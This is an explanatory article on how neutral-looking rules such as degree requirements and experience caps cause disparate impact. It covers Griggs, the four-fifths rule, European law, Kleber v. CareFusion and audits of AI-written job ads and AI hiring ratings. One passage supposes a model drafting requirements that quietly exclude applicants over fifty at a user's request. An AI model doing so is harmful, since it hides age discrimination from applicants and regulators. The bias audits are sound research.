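# Facially neutral criteria proposed by AI that encode disparate impact

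## How a neutral rule can discriminate

A facially neutral criterion is a rule whose wording mentions no protected group, meaning a group defined by a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Examples include a requirement that applicants hold a university degree and a line of code that subtracts points for a gap in employment. Such a rule can still exclude a much larger share of one group than of another, because groups differ in how many of their members can meet it. If the rule lacks an adequate justification, US lawyers call the harm disparate impact and lawyers in Europe and Britain call it indirect discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it.

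The idea that a neutral rule can discriminate is more than fifty years old and is now settled. Courts developed it in cases about rules that people wrote. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and code on request, now also draft job requirements, scoring programs and government regulations. How often the rules they draft discriminate is much less settled. The terms for discussing the problem come from the older cases, above all one about a power station.

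### Griggs v. Duke Power

Until 1965, the Duke Power Company openly segregated jobs by race at its Dan River Steam Station in Draper, North Carolina. Black employees worked only in the Labor Department, where the highest-paying job paid less than the lowest-paying job in any of the four all-white "operating" departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal ban on employment discrimination, took effect on July 2, 1965.

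The company dropped the racial restriction that year. Since 1955 it had required a high school education for initial assignment to any department except Labor, and it now required one for transfers out of Labor too. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees who wanted to work outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later it let existing employees without a diploma transfer if they passed two tests, the Wonderlic, which purports to measure general intelligence, and the Bennett, which covers mechanical comprehension. The company set the passing scores near the national median for high school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed.

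Thirteen of the plant's 14 Black employees sued, and in 1971 the Supreme Court decided for them without dissent. The justices did not overturn the lower courts' findings that the requirements had no racial purpose and that the company applied them fairly to both races. Duke Power had also offered to pay two-thirds of the tuition for workers who went back to finish high school. But Chief Justice Burger wrote that good intent does not excuse requirements that work as "built-in headwinds" for minority groups and are unrelated to ability to do the job (FindLaw, 2024).

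According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, so a Black man in the state was about a third as likely as a white man to meet the diploma rule (a ratio of 0.35). On a battery of tests that included the Wonderlic and the Bennett, 58% of white people and 6% of Black people passed, so a Black test-taker was about a tenth as likely as a white test-taker to pass (a ratio of 0.10).

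The schooling figures cover men across a whole state, and the test results come from a separate case before the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, so neither pair of figures describes Duke Power's own workers. The Court still accepted them as evidence of how the requirements would affect people at the plant. Anyone who examines a rule before using it has to rely on similar outside data, because nobody has applied under the rule yet.

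The decision depended on both the gap and the company's lack of evidence that either requirement selected better workers. The company had adopted the requirements without meaningful study. A vice president testified that it had judged they would generally improve the quality of the workforce. White employees without a diploma who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do their jobs well and win promotions. Between July 1965 and November 1966, non-graduates made up nearly the same share of promoted white employees as of the white workforce. The Court wanted a more specific justification because a drafter can claim that almost any requirement would generally improve quality.

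### The legal tests

Congress later wrote the doctrine into Title VII through the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the Act, the worker must first show that a particular practice disproportionately harms a group. The employer can then defend the practice by proving it "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", the statutory words that the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* quotes. If the employer proves this, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer has refused to adopt, meaning a rule that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

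The EEOC's *Select Issues*, a guide to software and AI in hiring, explains that the employer's defence requires a procedure that evaluates skills as they relate to the particular job. A general measure of applicants' ability, such as Duke Power's intelligence test, would not meet this requirement.

Employers usually prove job-relatedness with a validity study. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978) and other federal agencies adopted, an employer can show that scores correlate with job performance, that the test's content is a fair sample of the work, or that the test measures a trait that matters for the work. The study should include a search for alternatives, and if two procedures have substantially equal validity, the employer should use the one with less disparate impact. Evidence that justifies using a score as a pass mark may not be enough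 to justify ranking candidates by it.

A pass mark can cause problems even when it tests something the job requires. The Justice Department's brief came from a dispute over the Philadelphia transit authority's requirement that police recruits run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. Hardly anyone doubts that police officers need some stamina, but the parties disagreed about whether they needed that much. A drafter who picks a round number has usually not checked what level the job requires.

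European Union law starts from a similar idea, which it calls indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, this occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the rule and the means are appropriate and necessary. Other directives use nearly the same formula for sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The justification test goes back to a 1986 judgment on Bilka, a German department store whose pension scheme was harder for part-time workers to join. Most of its part-timers were women. The EU's Court of Justice held that the store had to show that its rule served a real business need and was suitable and necessary for meeting it.

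In Britain, section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 defines indirect discrimination. A provision, criterion or practice discriminates indirectly if it applies to everyone, puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and puts the claimant at that disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court considered a test that civil servants had to pass for promotion. Ethnic minority candidates passed at about 40% of the white rate, and nobody could say why. The court held that the claimants had to show that the test caused the disadvantage, but did not have to explain why it did.

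The US test and the European ones part company in several places:

- A European or British claimant can rely on what a rule *would* do, so a case can rest on expert evidence or common knowledge. A US plaintiff has to show that the practice causes a disparate impact, and in practice that nearly always means statistics.
- In the US the worker has to prove that a better alternative exists. In the EU and Britain the employer has to prove that its means were necessary, so a gentler rule that would have done the job undermines the employer's own defence.
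- British judges also weigh the harm to the group against the employer's need. A US employer that proves business necessity does not have to prove that the benefit was worth the harm.

A degree requirement with a modest but provable link to performance could therefore be lawful in Ohio and unlawful in Leeds, even on the same facts.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The standard measurement is simple arithmetic. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who pass a rule:

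selection rate = number selected from the group ÷ number of candidates in the group

Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group that does best:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

*Select Issues* gives the example of a personality test scored by an algorithm. In it, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants advance. The selection rates are 60% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.5.

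Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' name for disparate impact. This is a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate further, and the ratio alone neither proves nor rules out a violation. The EEOC has submitted a proposal to rescind the guidelines for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

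Small samples are the rule's best-known weakness. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, a 1979 companion to the guidelines, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75, below the rule's 0.8 threshold. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black rate would be 20% and the white rate 18.75%, and white applicants would have the lower rate. The agencies say they would not assume adverse impact from numbers like these without other evidence, such as the same gap persisting over a longer period.

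Even a fair lottery would fail the four-fifths test more often than not. If the employer drew its 19 hires at random from 80 white and 20 Black applicants, Black applicants would fall below the four-fifths line about 44% of the time and white applicants about 32% of the time. Both groups would stay above the line only when the draw produced exactly four Black hires, roughly one time in four.

With large numbers, the rule errs the other way and misses real disparities. The same EEOC document gives an example in which a ban on applicants with an arrest record disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so their ratio is 0.94, which looks acceptable. Yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be turned away. The agencies said they would count this as adverse impact because the figures are national and the difference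 is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. Any criterion that most people pass can hide a gap like this, and automated screens often apply several such criteria in a row.

The ratio also depends on who gets counted. People who never apply because they don't meet a requirement in the job advertisement are left out of the denominator. The guidelines account for this by allowing a smaller gap to count as adverse impact where the employer's conduct has discouraged one group from applying.

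Checking each characteristic separately can also miss an adverse impact on a combined group. If equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women take a test and pass at rates of 60%, 80%, 80% and 50%, white people pass at 70% and Black people at 65%. Men and women also pass at 70% and 65%, so both ratios are 0.93. But the ratio for Black women, compared with the groups that do best, is 0.63. In 1979 the agencies thought that a procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one against a subgroup, and they did not require employers to check. *Select Issues*, written decades later, does count an impact on a combined group and gives Asian women as its example.

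### Impact and treatment

Disparate treatment is the other main kind of discrimination under Title VII. It means intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. A recruiter who rejects applications because they come from women commits it, as does an employer that chooses a neutral-looking criterion in order to exclude women. A neutrally worded rule, such as a minimum height requirement, could therefore be a case of either disparate treatment or disparate impact, depending on why the employer adopted it.

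The two prohibitions can conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams, and on the exam for captain 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and of Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that discarding the exams itself violated Title VII. An employer may not discard results because of the race of the people who did well unless it has strong evidence that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. Employers may still consider fairness to all groups while designing a test, and doing so then carries much less legal risk than acting after the scores come in.

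Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, use New Haven to show that the impact ratio does not reflect whether a test measures anything relevant. In their simplified example, one of six candidates in the smaller group passes and eight of 18 in the larger group do, for a ratio of 0.38, which looks like heavy bias. If the employer then discards the test and promotes nobody, both groups have a rate of zero, which is perfect equality by that measure. They propose an index based on mistakes instead. Each group's score is the number of people wrongly passed minus the number wrongly failed, divided by the size of the group, and the index is the difference between the two scores. On a scale from −2 to 2, the index in the example is close to zero when the employer uses the test and 0.22 when the employer discards it.

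That matches the reasoning in *Ricci*, but it requires knowing who *should* have passed. Nobody knows this for a new criterion, and where records of good performance exist, they may come from prejudiced supervisors. The impact ratio doesn't require this knowledge, which is probably why it remains the usual first check.

### Biased decisions and biased specifications

Griggs was about a biased specification rather than a manager's decision to turn down one applicant, which is how people usually picture discrimination. A specification is the text or code that fixes how later decisions are made, such as a job requirement, a scoring function, a regulation, or the outcome that a statistical model has to predict. Because it governs many decisions, a biased specification harms a group rather than one person, even when it is applied with perfect consistency.

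Suppose 1,000 white men and 1,000 Black men, with the schooling of North Carolina in 1960, apply for a job that requires a high school diploma. A recruiter who applies the rule without error shortlists 340 white men and 120 Black men. If the diploma has nothing to do with the job, the rule has unfairly kept 220 more Black men than white men off the shortlist, even though every rejection followed it correctly. This harms more people than a prejudiced recruiter who rejects one qualified Black applicant. A recruiter who sometimes forgot to check for the diploma would have done less harm than one who always checked.

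The counterfactual test, a common way to look for bias in decisions, changes only the protected characteristic, or a name signalling it, and checks whether the outcome changes. Duke Power's diploma rule would pass this test, because a Black applicant without a diploma fails and would still fail with a white-sounding name. The lower courts similarly found that the company had applied its standards evenly. The harm shows up only when someone applies the rule to a whole population and compares how many people in each group it excludes.

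A rule can also reproduce bias from past decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that had more applicants than it could handle and developed a program in the 1980s to sort them. The school based the program on files from earlier years, when people had made the selections. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background because the earlier selectors had done so. It replaced many separate judgments, each open to argument, with one procedure that treated every new applicant in the same way.

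### How a language model could write such a rule

Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote for the Council of Europe about systems that learn from data to judge people, and he took his list of causes largely from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. Drafting a rule is a different job for a language model, but several of the causes still apply, at least in principle, and they suggest four ways a neutral rule could discriminate.

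AI probably most often proposes such criteria by copying existing ones. A language model learns from existing text, including job advertisements that are full of demands for degrees, unbroken careers and years of experience. When asked for the requirements of a warehouse supervisor, it tends to produce what such lists usually contain, whether or not anyone ever checked that a supervisor needs it. Duke Power likewise adopted its requirements without checking whether the jobs needed them.

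A neutral rule can also discriminate because its criteria were chosen for convenience. A model writing a scoring function can only use the columns in its data, and the easiest one to use may well be a proxy, which is a feature that carries information about membership of a protected group. Postcode is an example in a city where people of different races live apart.

The model may also choose a poor prediction target, the outcome a statistical model is built to predict. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further out, they will be late more often because of traffic and bad public transport. A system built on that definition will rate them lower even when they do better work than their colleagues. Because punctuality sounds like a reasonable criterion,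 a reviewer could easily approve it.

Finally, the user may intend the discrimination. Somebody who wants fewer applicants over fifty can ask a model for requirements that will have that effect without mentioning age, and the model may provide them. The requirements would look the same as ones written without that intent, but choosing them in order to exclude older applicants is disparate treatment.

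## Job advertisements and requirements written by AI

The wording of a job advertisement can discourage some readers from applying, and its requirements can disqualify people who do apply. A phrase like "We love to compete" can discourage readers but can't disqualify anyone, because no applicant can fail it. A requirement like "Five years' experience" can do both, since people who fall short of it may not apply.

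Griggs was about job requirements, but research on AI-written advertisements has mostly studied wording, probably because wording is easier to measure. Researchers can count words from a published list, whereas to measure the effect of a requirement they need data on who can meet it.

### Masculine wording in AI-written advertisements

The best-known list of gendered words in job advertisements comes from a 2011 paper by Gaucher, Friesen and Kay. They found that advertisements in male-dominated occupations contained more words associated with male stereotypes, such as "competitive" and "dominant". Women in their experiments found advertisements less appealing when masculine words outnumbered feminine ones. Researchers often describe the masculine words as "agentic" and feminine words such as "supportive" and "collaborative" as "communal".

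Borchers, Gala and colleagues (2022), in *Looking for a Handsome Carpenter! Debiasing GPT-3 Job Advertisements*, applied this list and several others to job advertisements written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They used neutral prompts such as "Write a job ad for a carpenter" to generate 5,400 advertisements, including one for a handsome carpenter. The prompts covered 15 occupations, five that GPT-3 associated mainly with men, five mainly with women and five with neither. For comparison, the team collected 1,275 real advertisements for the same occupations from a British job site.

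The team scored the advertisements by counting words from six lists and checking which counts were correlated. Masculine words tended to appear alongside superlatives and upbeat, intense or dominant language, so the team averaged all these counts into one score for male bias. The real advertisements scored 15% lower than GPT-3's.

The team then tried two ways of lowering GPT-3's score. Asking for fairness in the prompt, for example with "Compose an unbiased job ad", changed the average by only about 1%. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen examples, worked much better. Fine-tuning on the least biased tenth of the real advertisements, 127 in all, lowered GPT-3's score to 42% below its original level. Using the most biased tenth instead raised it to 9% above that level.

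These results support the idea that a model copies the advertisements it learned from, but they are weaker evidence about bias. The score leaves out feminine words, so an advertisement could discourage men and still appear unbiased. GPT-3 may also have scored badly partly because its advertisements read like sales copy.

Fine-tuning on real advertisements removed masculine words, but it also tripled the average length of the generated advertisements, from 82 words to 260, and added details such as required experience. Borchers and colleagues counted these changes as greater realism. They did not measure whom the added requirements would exclude.

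Few audits cover later models, and their results conflict. *Uncovering Gender Bias in AI-Generated Job Ads*, a student poster by Yanni from the University of Vienna, used the 2011 list to compare 836 advertisements written by GPT-4 with 839 written by people. Of GPT-4's advertisements, 78.5% were male-coded and 7.9% were female-coded. Of the human-written ones, 15.1% were male-coded, 15.5% were female-coded and 69.4% were neutral.

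The gap is large, but the poster deserves only modest weight. Yanni does not report matching the two samples by occupation, and the masculine words in GPT-4's advertisements included "analytical" and "decisions", which are common in descriptions of office work. If the samples covered different jobs or the human-written texts were much shorter, that could explain part of the gap.

The other figures come from companies that sell software for writing or correcting job advertisements and so have an interest in the results. Develop Diverse studied 1,439 advertisements and reported that GPT-4's were on average 29.3% more biased than human-written ones. Textio's *ChatGPT writes job posts* describes ChatGPT's generic posts as mostly gender-neutral or close to it, with some bias across hundreds of examples. All of these audits cover models now several generations old. They give some reason to suspect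 that AI-written advertisements lean masculine, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how strongly current ones do.

### Whether wording changes who applies

Masculine wording in job advertisements harms women only if it changes what they do, such as whether they apply. The evidence that it does is weaker than one might expect from the popularity of lists of gendered words.

The largest study, *Language in job advertisements* by Hu, Denier and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus*, is observational. It compared the wording of 28.6 million British advertisements from 2018 to 2023 with the make-up of the workforce in 189 combinations of industry and occupation. The researchers estimated that moving one point along a 100-point scale, from masculine traits such as "confident" towards feminine ones such as "caring", reduced women's share of the workforce by 0.26 percentage points. They estimated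 that signs of a family-friendly job, such as parental leave or flexible work, raised it by 0.31 percentage points for each point on the scale. Wording about diversity had no detectable effect on the racial make-up of the workforce.

These estimates rest on the doubtful assumption that an advertisement's length affects the share of women only through its wording. Employers also write to suit the workforce they already have, and Hu and colleagues found that advertisements in fields with more women mentioned more feminine traits. They used length as an instrument to separate the effect of wording on the workforce from the effect of the workforce on wording. But longer advertisements may also list more requirements. Gorny, Nieken and Trenkle (2026) report in *The Gender of Opportunity* that longer lists of required skills go with fewer applications, especially from women. If length affects the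 share of women through requirements, the estimated effect of wording could include the effect of those requirements.

*The Gendering of Job Postings in the Online Recruitment Process* (Castilla and Rho, 2023) found a much smaller effect in the opposite direction. The study combined data on 296,000 US postings and 487,000 job seekers with an experiment on another 2,500 job seekers, according to the trade site ERE. In the observational data, women were slightly more likely to apply when the wording was more feminine, but MIT Sloan, Castilla's business school, describes the differences as very small.

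Randomised experiments on job boards help explain why the average effect is so small. Spanish job titles traditionally use the masculine form for everyone, so "ingeniero" covers engineers of both sexes. For *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* (2023, revised 2026), Del Carpio and Fujiwara worked with Get on Board, a Latin American job board for the technology sector. In 2020 its staff rewrote a random half of the advertisements with forms that include women, such as "ingeniera/o".

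Across 2,201 advertisements, the rewriting had no effect on women's share of applicants. The estimate was −0.1 percentage points, precise enough to make an average gain of much more than one point unlikely. But where staff had rewritten few of the similar advertisements posted around the same time, the share rose by 3.7 points, compared with a norm of 14.6%.

Del Carpio and Fujiwara conclude that women take unusual wording as a sign of a better employer, and that the wording no longer signals this once most employers use it. In a second experiment, they surveyed 546 women who had trained for technology jobs. When the wording was gender-neutral, the women said they were more likely to apply and rated their chances of being chosen higher, but they were no more likely to think they met the requirements.

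If this explanation is right, wording will matter less as more employers rely on the same few models, because readers can learn little about any one employer from masculine or carefully neutral words that appear in nearly every advertisement. But requirements matter more as they spread, because the more employers require a degree, the fewer jobs remain for people without one.

Gorny and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Germany, changing titles such as "Entwickler" (developer) to the gender-inclusive "Entwickler:in". Across 1,898 advertisements, they also found no average effect. In business and management jobs, however, applications from women rose by about half, and applications from men did not fall. Gorny and colleagues think the new titles work where women are still unsure what an employer will be like, though they had not predicted which fields would show an effect.

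The evidence that wording deters people is stronger for age than for sex. In *Help Really Wanted?* (2022), Burn, Firoozi and colleagues posted invented advertisements for administrative, retail and security jobs. Some contained phrases close to common stereotypes about older people's communication skills, physical ability and skill with technology. Advertisements with one such phrase on each subject drew applicants 2.5 years younger on average. The researchers estimate that this deterrence could reduce the hiring of older workers about as much as direct discrimination does, although they warn that the comparison may not hold outside their experiments.

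The age phrases may have had more effect because they resemble requirements. A line about technology skills describes what the employer expects applicants to be able to do, which an inclusive job title does not. Burn and colleagues suggest that some employers choose such phrases because they look natural in an advertisement, and because a hiring discrimination claim is less likely to succeed when fewer older people apply.

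### How models respond to wording

Job boards and staffing agencies now use language models to match openings with candidates, so wording could also affect who hears about a job. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this on six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, drafted 40 job advertisements, half of them agentic and half communal, and researchers then edited the drafts by hand. Six models each rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate whose profile gave a gender and almost nothing else.

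The average rating for women was 6.72 with agentic advertisements and 7.53 with communal ones. For men, it was 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the effect on women remained when the job titles were hidden, so it came mainly from the descriptions. Women scored 0.13 points below men with agentic wording and 0.42 above them with communal wording, so the larger gap favoured women, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the effect a penalty on women.

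A second test used pairs of advertisements with the same job title. One version welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds and promised fair evaluation. The other contained phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style", which Kitahara and Yamaguchi based on research into how elite firms exclude people by race and class.

| Race given in the profile | Inclusive wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Change |
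|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |

Every group scored lower with the "cultural fit" wording, and Black candidates lost the most, but white candidates had the lowest average with either wording. Across the six models combined, the "cultural fit" wording removed an advantage non-white candidates had with the inclusive wording, but it did not put them behind white candidates. The exception was the Mistral model, which scored non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones.

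The empty profiles probably exaggerated these effects, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge. When an advertisement welcomes underrepresented groups and the profile gives only a candidate's race, the model can respond only to race. The two researchers also caution that larger models may behave differently. Still, models rarely refuse to choose on demographic grounds. *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) describes an audit in which models chose between male and female candidates for real job postings. Llama-3.1 declined to choose in 6% of cases, and the other models in 1.5% or fewer.

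Kitahara and Yamaguchi also had the models play job seekers and rate their own interest. The "cultural fit" wording lowered interest by 0.73 points when the prompt gave no race, by 0.68 for a white job seeker, and by 1.60 for a Black one. They see this as an easy way to find wording that would deter minority applicants. However, a model's imitation of a Black job seeker is poor evidence of what Black job seekers do, and they acknowledge that the ratings do not predict human behaviour.

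They propose that organisations using such models audit every advertisement in four steps:

1. Count the agentic, communal, inclusive and exclusionary words, and flag an advertisement in which one kind that triggers bias dominates.
2. Have the model that the organisation actually uses score the advertisement for candidates who differ only in their group, and also have it play job seekers from each group.
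3. Turn the scores into selection rates at a realistic cut-off, and send the advertisement for revision or human review if any group's impact ratio falls below four-fifths.
4. Keep the results and revisions as records for the EU's AI Act, which classes recruitment systems as high-risk.

This audit could catch a model that reacts badly to certain phrases, but, like any counterfactual test, it would miss a discriminatory requirement such as Duke Power's diploma rule.

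### An experience cap in court

In 2014, Dale Kleber answered an advertisement from CareFusion, a medical technology company, for a senior in-house lawyer with "3 to 7 years (no more than 7 years)" of relevant experience. Kleber was 58 and had more than seven years of experience, and the company hired a 29-year-old. A list of gendered words would not have flagged the advertisement.

A cap on experience is close to a cap on age, because few lawyers in their late fifties have practised for less than seven years. According to Law and the Workplace's *Seventh Circuit Limits ADEA Protections for Job Applicants* (2019), CareFusion said it worried that a more experienced lawyer would find the simpler duties unsatisfying and leave.

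The courts never decided whether that reason was good enough. In *Kleber v. CareFusion Corp.* (2019), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held 8–4 that outside applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA). The relevant clause forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify his employees" in ways that, because of age, deprive "any individual" of job opportunities or "otherwise adversely affect his status as an employee".

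The majority gave three main reasons:

- The words "status as an employee" show that the "individual" in the clause must already work for the employer.
- Neighbouring parts of the Act mention applicants expressly. The rule for trade unions, for example, protects a person's status "as an employee or as an applicant for employment".
- *Griggs* interpreted the same language in Title VII, but the people who sued Duke Power already worked there. In 1972 Congress added applicants to that part of Title VII, and it has never done the same for the ADEA.

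Judge Hamilton, writing for three of the dissenters, answered that refusing to hire people has the most dramatic effect possible on their status as employees. He pointed out that the Supreme Court referred to "the job-seeker" in *Griggs*, and that Congress passed the ADEA partly because older people who lost their jobs had trouble finding new ones. He saw no reason why Congress would protect an employee who wanted a transfer but not an unemployed person who wanted the same job. Judge Easterbrook, the fourth dissenter, thought the text had no plain meaning and would have followed *Griggs*.

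The odd result is that an older CareFusion employee who applied for the same post could have brought the claim that Kleber could not. Outside applicants can still sue for disparate treatment, as Kleber did before dropping that claim to appeal. But they have to prove that the employer acted because of age, which would be especially hard if a model had suggested the cap and a recruiter had simply left it in.

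A federal regulation also forbids help-wanted notices that deter older people, and it lists "recent college graduate" as an example. Burn and colleagues describe CareFusion's cap as an extreme version of deterrent language.

### Requirements that models add

Nobody appears to have measured how often models add an experience cap like CareFusion's to a job advertisement when the employer has not asked for one. The same is true of degree requirements, minimum years of experience, licences and physical demands. The indirect evidence is mixed.

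Software for writing job requirements may produce unnecessary ones partly because of how developers have built it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (2023) describes a common method in which researchers split past postings into duties and requirements, then train a model to produce the requirements from the duties. A model trained this way is designed to copy past requirements. General chatbots learn from a much wider range of text, but recruiters have a similar worry about them. In *Recruiters caution against using AI to write job postings*, Nihill (2025) reported their opinion that AI had learned from "crappy" descriptions.

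Real job postings contain many requirements that a model could copy. *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), a study of US postings for privacy jobs, found that 73% required a degree. About 35% specified four to six years of experience, 29% specified one to three years, and 18% gave no figure. A model that imitated these postings faithfully would include a degree requirement about three times in four.

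The best experiment on AI-drafted postings suggests that models may make job requirements less specific. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton offered a random group of employers on an online labour market a first draft written by AI. These employers spent 44% less time writing, and their posts were more generic and less informative. In an example from MIT Sloan, an employer needs a programmer with at least four years of experience and a knowledge of Python and Julia, but the AI might ask for an "experienced go-getter".

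If a draft leaves out a numerical minimum, no applicant can be rejected for failing to meet it. But somebody still has to decide later what counts as "experienced", and may do so without writing the rule down. Vague wording may also deter some people, since Gorny and colleagues cite research showing that women apply more narrowly when an opening is ambiguous. The experiment dates from 2023, so its results may not apply to current models.

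A model can also make a job's requirements stricter without adding qualifications to the list. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, gave GPT-5.6 real job descriptions and had it classify the qualifications as required or preferred. The audit then assumed that any résumé with all the required qualifications should make the shortlist. That is a reasonable shortcut for an experiment, but an employer who did the same would be letting the model decide which missing qualifications can end an application. If the model moved a degree from "preferred" to "required", applicants without one would no longer qualify.

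Researchers could measure the impact of AI-written job requirements fairly easily. They could give a model only the duties of a job, count the requirements in its drafts and compare them with human-written advertisements for the same job. They could then calculate a rough impact ratio from census figures on who meets each requirement, like those the Supreme Court accepted in *Griggs*. Degree requirements would be a sensible place to start, because some models already favour candidates with degrees.

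## Degree preferences that name-swapping audits miss

Language models tend to rate job applicants with degrees above those without, even when the rest of the application shows that both can do the work. Chupilkin (2026), in *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, found this preference in all 18 models he tested. Most audits of hiring models would miss it, because they compare applicants who have the same education.

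Chupilkin invented applicants for a job, a loan and a rented apartment. Each profile described a man or a woman, Black or white, young or old, from a Western or a non-Western country, and with or without an undergraduate degree. The combinations made 32 profiles. Every model rated each profile ten times in each setting on a scale from 0 to 100, for 5,760 ratings per setting and 17,280 in all.

Everything else stayed the same within each setting. The job was operations manager at a logistics company, and every applicant had eight years of relevant experience, had managed 15 people, had every essential skill in the job description and had been rated a strong performer three years running. The borrowers all wanted $10,000, earned $50,000 and had a credit score of 680. The prospective tenants all earned $60,000 and had good references from their last two landlords.

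The table shows the average difference in points, followed by the number of models, out of 18, that leaned in that direction.

| Comparison | Hiring | Credit | Rental housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over men | 0.37 (17) | 0.53 (16) | 0.72 (17) |
| Black over white applicants | 1.14 (18) | 0.94 (14) | 1.62 (18) |
| Degree over no degree | 2.13 (18) | 1.54 (16) | 1.22 (12) |

In hiring, the models favored having a degree nearly twice as much as being Black and more than five times as much as being a woman. The degree preference was statistically significant in 16 of the 18 individual models for hiring, but in only ten for credit and eight for housing. The 95% confidence interval for housing ran from 0.14 to 2.29 points, so the average effect could be close to zero.

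The hiring ratings averaged 94.68 out of 100, and one in seven was a perfect 100. That left the models little room to separate good applicants from each other, so a two-point difference matters more than it may seem to.

Among the applicants, white men without degrees had the lowest average in all three settings and Black women with degrees had the highest, with gaps of about three to four points. The pooled results show no sign of a penalty for being Black. The degree preference could still harm Black applicants as a group, because Black adults in the US are less likely than white adults to hold degrees.

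### Audits that swap names

The usual way to check a hiring model for racial bias is a counterfactual test that comes from research on human employers. It uses two copies of the same résumé, one with a white-sounding name and one with a Black-sounding name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this test on 14 models with about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs. Each model was given 24,024 pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

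GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. A field experiment at large US employers found a somewhat smaller gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women.

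All the racial gaps would easily pass the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91% of applicants, so its impact ratio for Black names was about 0.98. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap, in favour of Black names, and its ratio for white names was about 0.93.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had already found in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) that several older models tended to favour women and minority candidates. They used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and changed the names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender. In a later version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest that this tendency comes from the extra training developers use to correct bias. Gao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but neither team tested it.

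Other audits have found the opposite. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarises a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which leading models favoured women but marked down Black men with identical qualifications. Relative to white men, GPT scored Black men 0.303 points lower and Black women 0.379 points higher in an earlier version of the study, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). These effects largely cancelled out, so Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.074 points below white ones. Gao and colleagues report race and gender separately, so their averages could also hide a penalty for Black men.

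Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, likewise found discrimination that fell hardest on Black men. *Who Gets the Callback?* tested six mid-sized open models on 332,044 advertisements from an Indian government job site and found that most preferred men, especially for better-paid jobs. Individual models chose the woman for anywhere from 1.4% to 87.3% of jobs.

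Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers set up the prompt. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya et al., 2026) had six models choose between equally qualified candidates, and all six favoured whoever came first in the prompt. With the effect of order averaged out, the models leaned towards the candidate from the marginalised group, so an audit that always listed the white man first could have reported the reverse.

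Averages can also hide instability. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write more than 900,000 summaries of invented résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the name, but the sentence judging the applicant's fit for the job sometimes did, mostly in extreme cases and without consistently hurting any one group.

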